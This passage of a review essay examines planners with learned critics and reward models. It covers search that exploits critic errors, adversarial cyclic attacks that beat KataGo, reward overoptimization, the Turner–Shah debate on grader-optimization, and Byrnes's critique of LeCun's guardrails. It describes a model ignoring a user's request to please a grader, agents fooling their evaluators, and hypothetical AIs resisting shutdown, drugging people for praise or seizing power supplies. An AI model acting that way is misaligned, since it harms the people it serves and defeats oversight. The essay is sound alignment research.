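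A critic that is accurate on real states may also fail in planning because the world model gives it unfamiliar ones. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a learned estimate of the time needed to reach a goal. With an accurate world model, using this estimate instead of the usual distance raised success on distant goals from 20 to 92 percent. With another version of the model, whose predicted states drifted away from real ones, the learned estimate achieved 34 percent success, while a simple linear estimate of position achieved 70 percent. The paper attributes the difference to the learned estimate's neural network extrapolating badly from the drifting states.

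More search can also make a critic useful. *V-VLAPS* (2026) added a learned value to a planner for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. With up to 600 seconds of search, the planner succeeded in 87.4 percent of 500 simulated episodes, both with and without the value. With up to 1,800 seconds, it succeeded in 91.6 percent with the value and 88.4 percent without it. This difference of 3.2 percentage points is about 1.7 standard errors if the episodes are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. There is no sign that the longer search exploited errors in the learned value.

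### How wrong are the critics in these planners?

TD-MPC2 and its successors train a policy alongside the planner. The policy suggests plans, and the critic learns the value of following the policy. But the planner chooses the actions the robot takes, so it also determines what data the system collects. Lin and colleagues blame this mismatch for the critic's lasting overestimates. Besides the errors of 15 and 2,159 percent described earlier, they measured overestimates of 231 percent for a trotting dog with 36 controls and 746 percent for a humanoid with 61 controls on a sliding task. The robots whose value the critic overestimated also made exaggerated movements, while robots trained with less of this mismatch moved more cautiously.

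Those percentages compare the critic's estimate with the return of the policy, not of the planner. Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, write the error that matters to the planner as

$$V_\phi - V^\pi = (V_\phi - V^p) + (V^p - V^\pi),$$

where $V_\phi$ is the critic's estimate, $V^p$ is the policy's return and $V^\pi$ is the planner's return. Suppose the critic estimates 120, the policy earns 80 and the planner earns 100. The critic is 50 percent too high for the policy but only 20 percent too high for the planner. If the critic were exactly right about the policy, it would underestimate the planner. The figures from Lin and colleagues therefore probably overstate how far the critic overestimates the planner's return, assuming that the planner does better than the policy.

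Ye and Elsheikh measured the critic's error against the planner's return. They tested BMPC and BOOM, two successors of TD-MPC2 that train the policy to imitate the planner. On a humanoid running task, BMPC's average error was between 55 and 82 percent at three points during training, and BOOM's fell from 69 to 29 percent. The planner may find several good but different actions in the same situation, and the simple bell-curve policy in both systems cannot represent them all. When Ye and Elsheikh used a more flexible policy, the error fell below 7 percent. Returns on seven humanoid tasks were also 12 percent higher on average than BOOM's, although better suggestions from the policy could account for part of that gain. The errors are absolute values, so they do not show whether the critics were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

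In Spieler and Behnke's experiments on the running dog, the critic underestimated values most when they trained TD-MPC2 without its planner. Without the planner, the critic predicted almost the same low value for every episode. Training with the planner made the underestimates much smaller. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the planner's random samples explored better behaviour and so corrected the critic. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' argument, because a planner that finds good states collects data that correct underestimates there but may leave overestimates uncorrected in the states it avoids.

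None of these three studies varied the amount of search while keeping a trained critic fixed. They measure the errors a planner might exploit, but not how much of that error it exploits.

### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo, a superhuman Go program, combines tree search with a neural network that estimates who will win from a given position. Its search uses the exact rules of Go, so its mistakes cannot come from a learned world model.

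*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Its "cyclic" attack draws KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. KataGo does not detect the danger in time. It lost all 1,048 games with one visit per move, which is almost no search, and still lost 973 of 1,000 with 4,096 visits per move.

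KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training data. Against an updated network, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo used one visit, and none of 400 when it searched. But the researchers trained the attacker further, and it beat the updated networks too. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new cyclic attacker won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. The developer added more positions, but another attacker won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

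Within each contest, KataGo tended to lose less often as it searched more, so these results do not show a planner choosing worse moves because it searched harder. Training the opponent exposed the critic's errors. But the attacks show that a critic can support superhuman play and still be badly wrong in positions that were rare in its training games. They also show that thousands of simulations with exact rules may not fix such an error, and that training on known examples can leave related errors in place.

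### Learned reward models and best-of-n selection

A reward model is another kind of learned evaluator, usually trained on people's judgments about which of two answers or behaviours is better. It rates the answer or behaviour itself, whereas a critic predicts what will follow.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when language models optimize such an evaluator. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its judgments. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the smaller reward model picks one. The quality of the chosen answer, according to the large model, followed

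$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the unselected answers. Quality rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Because $d$ grows slowly, from 1.35 for 16 answers to 2.43 for 1,000, a decline may appear only after a very large increase in the number of answers.

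Bakshi and Bose studied this question in robot planning. In their main experiments, the planner simulated each plan with the true physics, so world-model errors could not explain the results. A reward model trained on comparisons scored each step of a 20-step plan, and no critic scored what came afterwards. They used MPPI and made it search harder by concentrating its weight on the highest-scoring plans.

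| Task | Training comparisons | True return, gentler search | True return, harder search |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 2,000 from crowd workers | 480 | 262 |
| One-legged hopper | 2,000 from crowd workers | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer | 500 synthetic | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | 2,000 synthetic | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate | 500 synthetic | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate | 2,000 synthetic | 977 | 319 |

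Training on more comparisons made hard search safe for the drawer task but not for the plate task. The starkest result came from a reward model trained on 300 comparisons made by one of the researchers. With that model, a gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but harder searches never opened it. High agreement with the comparisons held back for testing did not make a hard search safe, since the reward models agreed with 75 to 97 percent of them across the experiments.

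Bakshi and Bose also ran the planner with the true reward in place of the learned one. On the cheetah, harder search then raised the return from 884 to 980, so the learned reward had caused the decline. On the hopper, harder search lowered the return even with the true reward, from 575 to 396. The hopper often fell over later in the episode, beyond the planner's 20-step horizon. Part of the hopper's decline in the table may therefore come from the short horizon rather than the reward model. A critic is meant to estimate the return beyond that horizon.

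Some recent robots sample many actions and use a learned network to choose among them, so the researchers also tested best-of-n selection. With a reward model trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, choosing the best of 16 actions did worse than taking a single noisy action. Khalaf and colleagues describe a "hacking threshold" for language models, the number of samples beyond which drawing more reduces true value. The robot result shows that this threshold has a counterpart in robotics and that it can be very low.

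### Which results are about critics?

The clearest declines in performance with harder search come from planners without critics. Tian and colleagues measured exploitation of a world model, and Bakshi and Bose measured exploitation of a reward model. Both resemble exploitation of a critic, because the planner selects plans that score highly under a slightly inaccurate learned model. The effect may differ in size with a critic, though, because a critic's error enters the score only once, at the end of the plan, and depends on how well the critic predicts events beyond the horizon.

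The experiments by Hu and Xu, by Sommer and Schilling, and in *V-VLAPS* used trained critics, as did the contests with KataGo, and their results are mixed. Free search did worse than no search in Hu and Xu's experiments. The effect depended on the task and the search method in Sommer and Schilling's, and more search tended to help in *V-VLAPS* and the KataGo contests. A direct test would combine the best features of these designs by giving a planner exact physics and a trained critic at the end of its horizon, with researchers carrying out its plan after every round. None of these studies ran that test.

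## Does an agent that maximizes evaluations of plans pursue what is evaluated?

Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), argued in a series of essays in 2022 that a system that searches for highly rated plans is trying to get high ratings. When such a system picks a plan that its critic overrates, it is natural to call the choice a mistake, as if the system had been trying to do the task and misjudged the plan, but Turner counts the choice as a success for the system.

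### The argument in four steps

Turner considers designs with two parts, an *actor* that proposes plans and a *grader* that evaluates them. Suppose engineers want an AI to make as many diamonds as possible. They could build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, then train an actor to look for plans that the grader rates highly. Turner objects to this even if the training works perfectly. He calls the result *grader-optimization*, and later defined it as the case in which the grader's output is the main or only quantity the actor optimizes. The argument goes as follows:

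1. The actor's main or only aim is to find a plan that gets a high evaluation.
2. No grader that people can build is right about every plan, and some plans get a higher evaluation than any plan that would really make a lot of diamonds.
3. A capable actor with a large space of plans to search will find plans like these, since it looks for anything that raises the evaluation.
4. The actor therefore carries out a plan that scores well and makes few diamonds. It is aligned to evaluations of diamond-making, not to diamonds.

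Step 4 combines two conclusions. The first, that the actor aims at evaluations, follows from step 1 alone and would be true even with a flawless grader. The second, that few diamonds get made, also requires steps 2 and 3, which depend on how good the grader is and how well the actor searches.

Turner illustrates the argument with a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She can give him one of two motives. "Value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing what his mother would judge to be working hard and behaving well, so he uses a mental model of her to rate each plan and picks the one with the highest rating.

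At first both children study. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and evaluation-child's model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve time near the teacher, so he studies a little less. As he gets much smarter, he works out how her judgment operates and finds that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to scribble the symbols, because doing so involves no hard work.

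The scribbles are an exaggerated example, but Bohlinger and Peters's search over robot designs had a similar result on a small scale. It raised a critic's estimate while actual performance collapsed.

Turner also denies that an evaluation of diamond-making is a close stand-in for diamonds. He expects a person who loves pink diamonds and a person who loves white ones to both make diamonds, even if they become superintelligent, but he does not expect this of an AI that aims at evaluations. The comparison is an appeal to intuition, and it is persuasive because of steps 2 and 3. An evaluation can be high for reasons unrelated to diamonds, whereas a taste for pink diamonds still leads someone to make diamonds.

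### What Turner does not count

Grading an agent during training differs from grader-optimization. If engineers reward a robot each time it touches a diamond, the reward changes the robot's network, but the trained robot may aim at diamonds, at shiny things or at nothing in particular. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner compares the training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

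An earlier essay by Turner, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), makes the same point about reinforcement learning. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose the reward over the task if it could have only one. For example, it would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza. Turner argues that training with reward need not produce a reward optimizer. But he added a note in 2023 that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a world model. The essay is therefore no reassurance about a planner that consults its critic at every decision.

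Physical tampering with the grader is also a separate problem, because the grader need not exist as an object. It could be the rating that Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it, and an actor can look for plans that would have fooled him even though he is dead. Daniel Dewey had proposed to remedy tampering by letting the agent's current evaluation function judge each imagined future, instead of having the agent predict what the function will output later. An agent built this way gains nothing by planning to rewrite its evaluator, because the present version rates that future. LeCun's planner works like this, since its current critic rates the predicted states. Turner's objection still applies to it, because evaluation-child also uses his present model of his mother.

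A person whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun is a grader-optimizer, but a person who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not. Turner also sets aside graders that approve only a single plan written in advance, because nothing can fool them. Such graders are useless when people want an AI to find a plan they could not have specified themselves.

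### Do trained agents aim at their graders?

Step 1 describes a design, which leaves open whether training ever produces agents that fit it. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner separates two behaviors that people call reward hacking. One is specification gaming, such as a language model cutting corners on a coding task, which he says happens often. The other is optimizing reward itself, either by tampering with it or by searching for the input that most activates a reward model. He said there was no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering.

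OpenAI has since studied something close to it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about a grader's preferences cause its behaviour. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number, and answers 4. Because a model may not believe claims in its prompt, the researchers also changed its beliefs by training it on articles and textbooks written as though a given claim were true.

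The odd-number case fits step 1 well, because the model ignored the user's request in favor of what it took to be the grader's preference. It does not show a model searching for inputs on which a grader errs. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* also describes a disagreement about the motive. One side holds that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The other holds that a model from Anthropic's Opus series behaves as if it obeyed an overpowering urge, without pursuing any goal such as pleasing a judge. For a planner with a critic, no experiment is needed to settle these questions, because the search code maximizes the critic's score regardless of the effects of training.

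### How good does a grader have to be?

Turner is about 95 percent confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90 percent confident that they will not even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. *Inner and outer alignment* gives three reasons for a similar 95 percent estimate: the adversary is superintelligent, real tasks have no crisp definition, and the space of inputs is exponentially large. For example, ten possible actions at each of thirty steps give $10^{30}$ plans.

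Turner argues that checking a plan stops being easier than devising one when the actor knows how the grader works and tailors plans to deceive it. He therefore sees little hope in making both smarter together, although many people expect the grader to have the advantage because checking is easier. He also suspects that the difficulty has little to do with the goal, and that a superintelligent actor would fool a grader of flower-planting or dog-petting as surely as a grader of human welfare.

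Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that a grader does not have to be right about every plan, only good enough that the actor it faces cannot exploit its errors. Step 3 is indeed a claim about a particular actor. If one plan in a billion is a trap, a planner that samples 9,000 plans at random for each decision would find a trap about once in 110,000 decisions. A planner that repeatedly moves toward higher-scoring plans could find one much sooner, and evaluation-child, who studies the grader, could find one sooner still.

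Step 2 is also a stronger claim than it looks. An error does no harm unless it makes a bad plan score higher than the best good one. Bertsekas showed that when a planner has an exact model, a critic can be wrong in every state and still lead to perfect choices if its errors are small enough. Turner considered capping the grader's output at 1, so that good plans could at least tie with bad ones, but expected many bad plans to reach the cap.

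Retraining KataGo on known attacks did not stop new ones, which supports Turner's view of steps 2 and 3. But unlike a planner's own search, the attackers trained specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses.

Shah's reply assumes a grader with more information than the one Turner pictured. Turner's grader receives only the finished plan, such as an instruction to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. Shah's would also receive all the reasoning behind the plan and even the actor's training history. It could then detect that the actor chose the sequence to deceive it. It could also reject any plan to make the actor smarter without improving the grader to match.

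The critics described so far rate a predicted state without any record of which other plans the planner tried or how it arrived at this one. Even if Shah's reply works for future graders, it offers these planners little protection beyond what their limited search already provides.

### Turner's alternative

Turner proposes building agents more like value-child. In his account, a value is an influence on decisions that is active in certain situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when it is in view, or planning to get some when hungry. If one habit disappears, the person still likes candy. Turner calls these decision-influences "nonrobust" because they are not right in every conceivable situation. They work well enough, he says, because they steer the agent's optimization and the agent does not optimize against them by searching for situations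 in which they fail.

He adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking would avoid plans that might fool it. Suppose it could imagine a plan involving a superintelligence so persuasive that, if the agent thought the plan through in detail, it would give the plan the highest number a computer can store. Before thinking it through, the agent predicts that it would be tricked and make fewer diamonds, so it rates thinking about the plan at −1 and goes back to improving its synthesis methods.

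Avoiding dangerous plans works only if the agent can recognize them before evaluating them. A person might manage that with a plan to consult a master manipulator. Current planners do much worse. In tests by Tian and colleagues, neither the predicted cost nor measures of novelty reliably identified the plans that would fail.

Wei Dai pointed out that people have values of the kind Turner describes and still invent cults and dangerous ideologies while trying to answer hard questions for themselves. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as many ideas, and could come across just as many bad ones. Turner accepted that people fall for such ideas, but put much of the blame on others who design ideas to win them over. He also granted that value-child can make terrible mistakes. Another commenter imagined value-child reading about neurosurgery for distraction and asking a friend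 to operate. Turner claims that value-child makes fewer such errors because he does not look for them.

It is unclear whether one can build a powerful agent this way. In a discussion titled *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one participant could not think of any reinforcement learning design that could become a strong general AI without searching for inputs that fool its value function. Turner suggests rewarding a pretrained model for collecting diamonds, in the hope that it comes to value them.

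### Would wrongly instilled values be any safer?

Shah asked what would happen if that hope failed. The mother might end up with an almost-value-child, who values challenges that require hard work, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Engineers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real diamonds, reward the AI for producing it, and so teach the AI to value pictures. Or they might teach it to value pretty, transparent rocks, and it might later cover the universe in clear quartz. An agent with such values pursues them as hard as a grader-optimizer pursues high evaluations.

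Turner answered that values need not be perfect. Two students can both care about school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning, but a single hugely overrated plan can ruin a grader-optimizer. Shah was worried about a value that points at the wrong thing. He had not claimed that values must be perfect, nor was he worried about deleting one small habit, so Turner's examples of candy and school don't address his concern.

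Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position in the comments, argued that engineers building a grader-optimizer have to make the actor aim at the grader's output and also build a grader that the actor can't exploit. He argued that engineers building a value-child only have to make the agent aim at diamonds.

Shah replied that instilling the right values and building a good grader both depend on judging correctly what the AI's plans will do. If trainers can't judge this, they reward the wrong plans and instil the wrong values, and if they can, they already have a good grader. Shah called the argument loose and acknowledged its main weakness, that judgments 80 percent of the way to correct might be enough to instil a value, while a grader under attack might need more than 99 percent.

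That weakness seems important. During training, the judge evaluates the plans of an agent that is still learning, and the judging may stop when training ends. A grader-optimizer's grader has to handle every plan the actor ever thinks of, including those it thinks of after it becomes much smarter. Shah objected that an agent with good values might not stay safe as it becomes smarter either, just as many people given the power to edit their own brains would probably harm themselves. The objection shows that the direct design has its own risks, but not that the two designs make equal demands on the judge.

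Turner summarized the disagreement by estimating how difficult each of them thought the work would be:

| Task | Turner | Shah, in Turner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent aim at a grader's output | very, very hard | hard |
| Make the agent value something directly | moderate to hard | hard |
| Get good results from an agent that aims at a grader's output | extremely hard | very hard |
| Get good results from an agent that values something directly | hard | hard |

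Shah did not think this resolved much, because he still had no definition of grader-optimization that supported the argument. He and Foster did come to agree that neither design was obviously better, and that tools for reading a model's internal reasoning would help with either. Foster still preferred direct values. Shah leaned towards grader-optimizers when people don't yet know what they want, because a grader can approve a plan that helps them decide, for example, between diamonds and sapphires.

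### Is the trouble with graders or with simple graders?

Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work, suspected that Turner's real target was narrower. The graders in Turner's examples are simple, never change, ignore warning signs such as a plan's sketchiness, and are applied to an enormous space of possible plans. A grader that compares a plan with a billion stored patterns and averages the results could lose some of those patterns and still work as before. Turner credits this tolerance for small flaws to values.

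Byrnes also thought that Turner's comparison, by leaving out the programmer, hid a conflict between the programmer's idea of a diamond and the AI's. If the two ideas differ, an AI that values diamonds directly will find what it sees as an excellent way to make diamonds and the programmer sees as a loophole.

After they talked, Turner blamed the apparent disagreement on his own unclear writing and added the definition containing "main or only". The definition addresses the complaint that he opposed all evaluation, but not the point about the programmer. Byrnes's list of features also turns a yes-or-no question into several questions of degree. This suits planners because engineers can retrain a critic, give it more information or restrict the plans it has to rate, and each change affects how often the search finds the critic's errors.

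### Agents that treat their estimates as fallible

Much of the later discussion turned on the difference between wanting a good result and wanting a good estimate. Let $\hat S(p)$ be the score of plan $p$ and $V(p)$ its true value. An agent that wants a high estimate and an agent that wants a good result choose

$$\arg\max_p \hat S(p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max_p \mathbb{E}\left[V(p) \mid \text{everything the agent knows}\right].$$

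Choosing the plan with the highest score and choosing the plan with the highest expected value give the same result if the score is all the agent knows and a higher score always means a higher expected value. The two rules can differ once the agent learns something about the errors in its score. Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse is an example of the second rule. Foster used the distinction to explain why only an agent that wants a high estimate has a reason to look for errors. An overrated plan gives that agent the estimate it wants, but can mislead an agent that wants good results into choosing a worse plan.

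Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, showed how the second agent could reason about its own search. Suppose it has its evaluator rate the plan "search as widely as possible and do whatever this evaluator rates highest". An evaluator that accounts for its own errors predicts that such a search will find a plan it overrates. It therefore gives the plan to search widely a low rating, and the agent searches less widely.

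Shah doubted that this separates the two designs. An agent that cannot reflect on its grader has no concept of a grader error, so it does not work against itself when it maximizes the grader's output. An agent that can reflect may want to protect its grader. Someone who wants only to believe that he owns diamonds might still study neuroscience before putting electrodes in his brain, in case the person who ends up with the belief is no longer him. An AI that values diamonds would also have to defend its concept of a diamond. If a cheaper process left impurities in the stones, the AI would have to work out how much impurity a diamond can contain.

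Shah is right that both agents can be consistent by their own standards. But the person with the electrodes protects his belief rather than the diamonds. Foster's distinction still matters to a designer who wants diamonds, because only an agent that cares about results will correct its estimate when it learns the estimate is too high.

### Is a planner with a critic a grader-optimizer?

The planner is a grader-optimizer by the letter of Turner's definition, if the whole score counts as the grader. Its search keeps the plans with the highest scores, and nothing else in its code affects the choice. Turner once suggested that one sign of a grader-optimizer is that it would strongly want to be handed the highest-rated plan in existence to carry out, whereas a person who compares many plans would not. If an engineer slips an overrated plan into a cross-entropy planner's samples and that plan outscores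 all the others, the planner selects it.

Turner's own sketch of an agent with values might do the same. The sketch is a short program that starts with an empty plan, samples five possible changes, predicts their consequences, and accepts the first change that its "diamond shard" rates as an improvement. It repeats this until it finds no better plan. The program surprised Shah because it looked to him like an ordinary planner with a grader. If the sampler proposed a change that the diamond shard wrongly rated as an improvement, the program would accept it.

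Turner gave two reasons why it was different, though he admitted that he had no exact definition. The first is that his program rates predicted diamonds, while a grader-optimizer would rate the predicted output of its own diamond evaluator. Byrnes drew a similar line between an agent that acts on its evaluations, as everyone does, and one whose world model includes its own evaluator and that aims to make that evaluator output a high number. On this reading, the robot planners in the earlier sections are not grader-optimizers, because their world models predict joint angles, blocks and doors, and contain no critic whose output the planners could try to raise.

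The second reason is where the plans come from. Turner expects an agent trained to make diamonds to propose plans about diamonds, and an agent trained to please an evaluator to propose plans for fooling it. Hu and Xu's experiments support the idea that the source of the plans matters, since their planner did far better when it searched only among plans from a policy trained on recorded behaviour. But the planner maximized a learned score with or without this restriction, so the restriction reduced exploitation without changing the system's aim.

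A planner can exploit its critic's errors without knowing about them. DINO-WM's planner exploited its world model's error on the Wall task, although nothing in the system represented that error. In step 3 of his argument, Turner describes an actor that looks for errors, but a search that only selects for high scores is enough to exploit them. Knowing about the errors would make more elaborate deception possible, as it does for evaluation-child, and would also let an agent avoid them.

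Suppose plan A scores 5 and is worth 5, and plan B scores 6 but is worth 2. Three systems each receive reliable information that plan B's score is 4 points too high.

| System | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that maximizes the raw score | B | B |
| Agent that wants a high evaluation | B | B |
| Agent that wants a good result and treats the score as evidence | B | A |

The planner makes the same choices as the agent that wants a high evaluation. That agent understands the information but does not care about it, whereas the planner's calculation has no way to use it.

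An engineer could subtract known errors from the score before the search compares plans. The planner would then choose A. Its code would still maximize a single number, so under a literal reading of Turner's definition it would still be a grader-optimizer, with a better grader. A planner with a perfect critic and a perfect world model would be one too, and it would always choose the best plan it found. We can therefore predict little about a system's behavior from the label. Its behavior depends on how large the score's errors are on the plans the search can reach, and on whether anything outside the search corrects them.

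In Turner's alternative, the agent itself does part of that work by deciding which plans are too risky to think about. The planners described so far cannot do this, because their plans consist of movements or game moves, and none of those is a decision to stop searching.

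## Does a hard-wired cost make such a system controllable?

Turner's objection is about the learned part of a planner's score. LeCun's argument that engineers can make such planners safe relies on the other part, the cost the designer writes.

### The case for guardrails

LeCun's 2022 paper suggests that the immutable intrinsic cost could include social terms as well as physical ones such as a low battery. The social terms would make human company and praise rewarding for the agent and human pain unpleasant. According to Meta AI's summary of the design, violating "hard-coded behavioral constraints" can also raise the cost.

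In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) splits the objective into two parts. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and the *guardrails* are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner applies guardrails to every predicted state, so a plan with a good predicted outcome is still penalized for any harm predicted along the way. In a planner that works at several levels of detail, guardrails apply at each level. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, they would cover both the choice of a taxi to the airport and the walk down to the street.

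LeCun made the boldest version of the argument in *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich in June 2026 (LeCun, 2026). He said that developers make a language model safe by fine-tuning it, but users can always find a way to break that conditioning, or "jailbreak" the model. A planner with guardrails, he argued, has to optimize them with every output, so it can be "intrinsically safe", and "you can't jailbreak a system like this". In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why fine-tuning falls short. Developers can train a model on common questions, but there are infinitely many others, which the model may answer with nonsense.

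LeCun also objects to systems that choose actions without predicting the results. His slides for an April lecture at Brown University, also called *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), contrast planners with these systems, which map a state directly to an action. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) quotes him as saying that acting this way "might be dangerous".

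### What engineers gain from written terms

Suppose a hospital has delivery robots that keep 1 metre from people, and it now wants them to keep 2 metres from patients. If the distance is written into the cost, an engineer can change the number and see the effect in the robot's next plan. If the robot learned to keep its distance by imitating human operators, no line of code contains the number, so the engineers would have to record new demonstrations, retrain the robot, and test whether it had learned the new distance without losing other skills.

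Written terms also help after an accident. The planner can log how much each term contributed to the chosen plan's score, so investigators can tell whether the task term outweighed the guardrail or the guardrail failed to detect the person. These are advantages over a system trained only by imitation, even if the guardrail sometimes fails.

However, a changed term does not take full effect at once, because the critic has learned to predict the old cost. The new distance would immediately affect the next few steps, but the critic's estimate of later costs, which can be most of the score, would still reflect the old distance. Engineers could update the critic by recomputing the costs of the remembered states and retraining it on those costs.

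It also matters who can change the cost. The 2022 paper describes it as immutable, whether by learning or by "external modifications", but an engineer who adds a term is modifying it from outside. Presumably LeCun means that the machine and its users cannot change the cost, but the people who maintain it can.

Language models differ less from such a system than the talks suggest. In the interview, LeCun says some systems have a language model write many candidate answers and a separate network choose the best, which he calls a very primitive form of search. Engineers could add a guardrail to that selection step too.

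### Byrnes's objection

A sensor can measure a robot's battery level but not whether people are content. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows how to code a cost term for something like people's contentment. He thinks LeCun's design might lead to AI that is controllable and kind, but only if someone solves this problem first.

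The 2022 paper describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers would build them. In his version, a robot records video while moving around at random. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings into one number, with pain lowering it, and train a network to predict that number from any frame. They then freeze the network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

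The term is now immutable, but it is also a learned model, so the system has to generalize to unfamiliar inputs twice. The frozen model has to rate scenes unlike the frames that people labelled, and the critic has to predict the cost of plans unlike anything the system has done. Byrnes argues that in both cases the system itself searches for the inputs that the network gets wrong.

His example for the frozen model is an AI that gets good ratings by watching films of happy people, because the model rates the films as if they were real company. The AI starts making its own films. While adjusting the settings in iMovie, it finds that certain textures make the model's rating abnormally high, and it plays the result on a loop. The film is harmless, but the AI now has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

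To show how the critic could fail, Byrnes imagines an AI that can invent new technology. Some of the plans open to it would change the world more than anything in history, and the critic has no experience of anything like them. If the critic wrongly predicts a low cost for one strange plan, a wide search for good ideas is likely to find that plan. The AI would see it as a brilliant solution to every problem, though people would say it exploits an error in the critic.

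Both examples involve machines far more capable than today's robot planners, but Bakshi and Bose's experiments with learned reward models showed that the first problem already occurs on a small scale. The evidence for the second problem is more mixed.

Byrnes also describes failures that could occur even if both networks worked as intended. An AI could strap people to beds and give them heroin until they thanked it endlessly. This would get close to ideal ratings on all five questions, since the people would be joyful, free of pain and full of praise. Byrnes does not claim the AI would necessarily do this, and points out that he is not trying to get heroin himself, although it would presumably feel very good. But the example shows that the five questions leave out most of what people care about.

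Even cost terms that a sensor can measure may make an AI harder to control. If an AI is driven to keep its battery full and works out that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to charm them or to secure a power supply it can use without anyone's permission. Pain and curiosity, which LeCun also lists as possible drives, create similar incentives. Byrnes argues that removing those three drives would not be enough, because an AI with the goal of designing a better solar cell also benefits from staying switched on and gaining resources. This argument assumes an AI that can reason about people's intentions, which a block-pushing planner cannot do.

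### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design receives latent states, not raw video. That description is correct, and LeCun's Harvard slides also show the guardrails taking predicted state representations as input. A film of a happy person might then be easier to distinguish from a real happy person, because a good latent state could represent the difference.

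Byrnes accepted that this might make the first problem less severe, but he did not see why it would solve that problem, and the second problem remains. It could also make labelling much harder. Suppose the AI sees someone who feels physically well but is mentally distressed. The right label may depend on which of the two the latent state represents, and people cannot tell that from a list of numbers. Byrnes also asked how the cost could stay immutable if the latent features keep changing as the system learns.

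Roman Leventov, another commenter, suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into readable text. To deal with the changing features, Leventov proposed slowing the world model's learning until human understanding could keep up. At the higher levels of abstraction, the model might change little over any five-year period. That would protect the meaning of the cost, but the system would lose much of its ability to learn from experience.

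*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) gives a fuller reply. H-JEPA is the layered world model in LeCun's design. The main addition is an "Altruism Controller", which tracks how much the social terms and the self-interested terms usually contribute to a plan's cost in each context. Practical terms normally dominate when a robot opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife, but when it plans a whole day, the happiness of the people around it should matter more than a full battery. If self-interested terms influence a plan unusually strongly, the controller makes the system reconsider at a higher level or reconfigures the actor.

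The controller might catch a robot that neglects people to save power. It would be less effective against the errors in Byrnes's examples, because a plan that fools the Prosociality Score Model looks exceptionally social. The planner would choose the iMovie film for its social rating, so the controller would see no sign of self-interest.

Leventov also proposed adding parts to the critic that check whether a plan follows the standards of human disciplines such as ethics, physics and game theory. He thought the biggest difficulty might be that people disagree about these standards. Byrnes replied that he would not know what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. In response, Leventov proposed training the agent on the outputs of a language model that plays an "exemplary actor".

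Leventov concedes that the modified design has no ironclad guarantee, but argues that most other approaches to AI safety do not have one either. People have not solved the problem for themselves, since cults and social media exploit human drives that evolved before they existed.

Byrnes asks LeCun in the essay to respond, but neither LeCun nor AMI Labs, the company he now chairs, appears to have done so publicly. LeCun comes closest to an answer in the Harvard slides from the following year, where he says that people will solve alignment through trial and error, testing systems in closed-off environments. He compares writing objectives for AI to making laws, which people already do for "human and superhuman entities".

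Legislators usually close a loophole after someone has used it. Engineers can fix AI systems the same way if the failures show up in tests and are repairable. But tests can miss rare errors, and a repair can leave related errors in place, as it did in KataGo. Byrnes expects the same difficulty here, because researchers do not know how to make a network reliable on inputs that a person or a search has selected to fool it.

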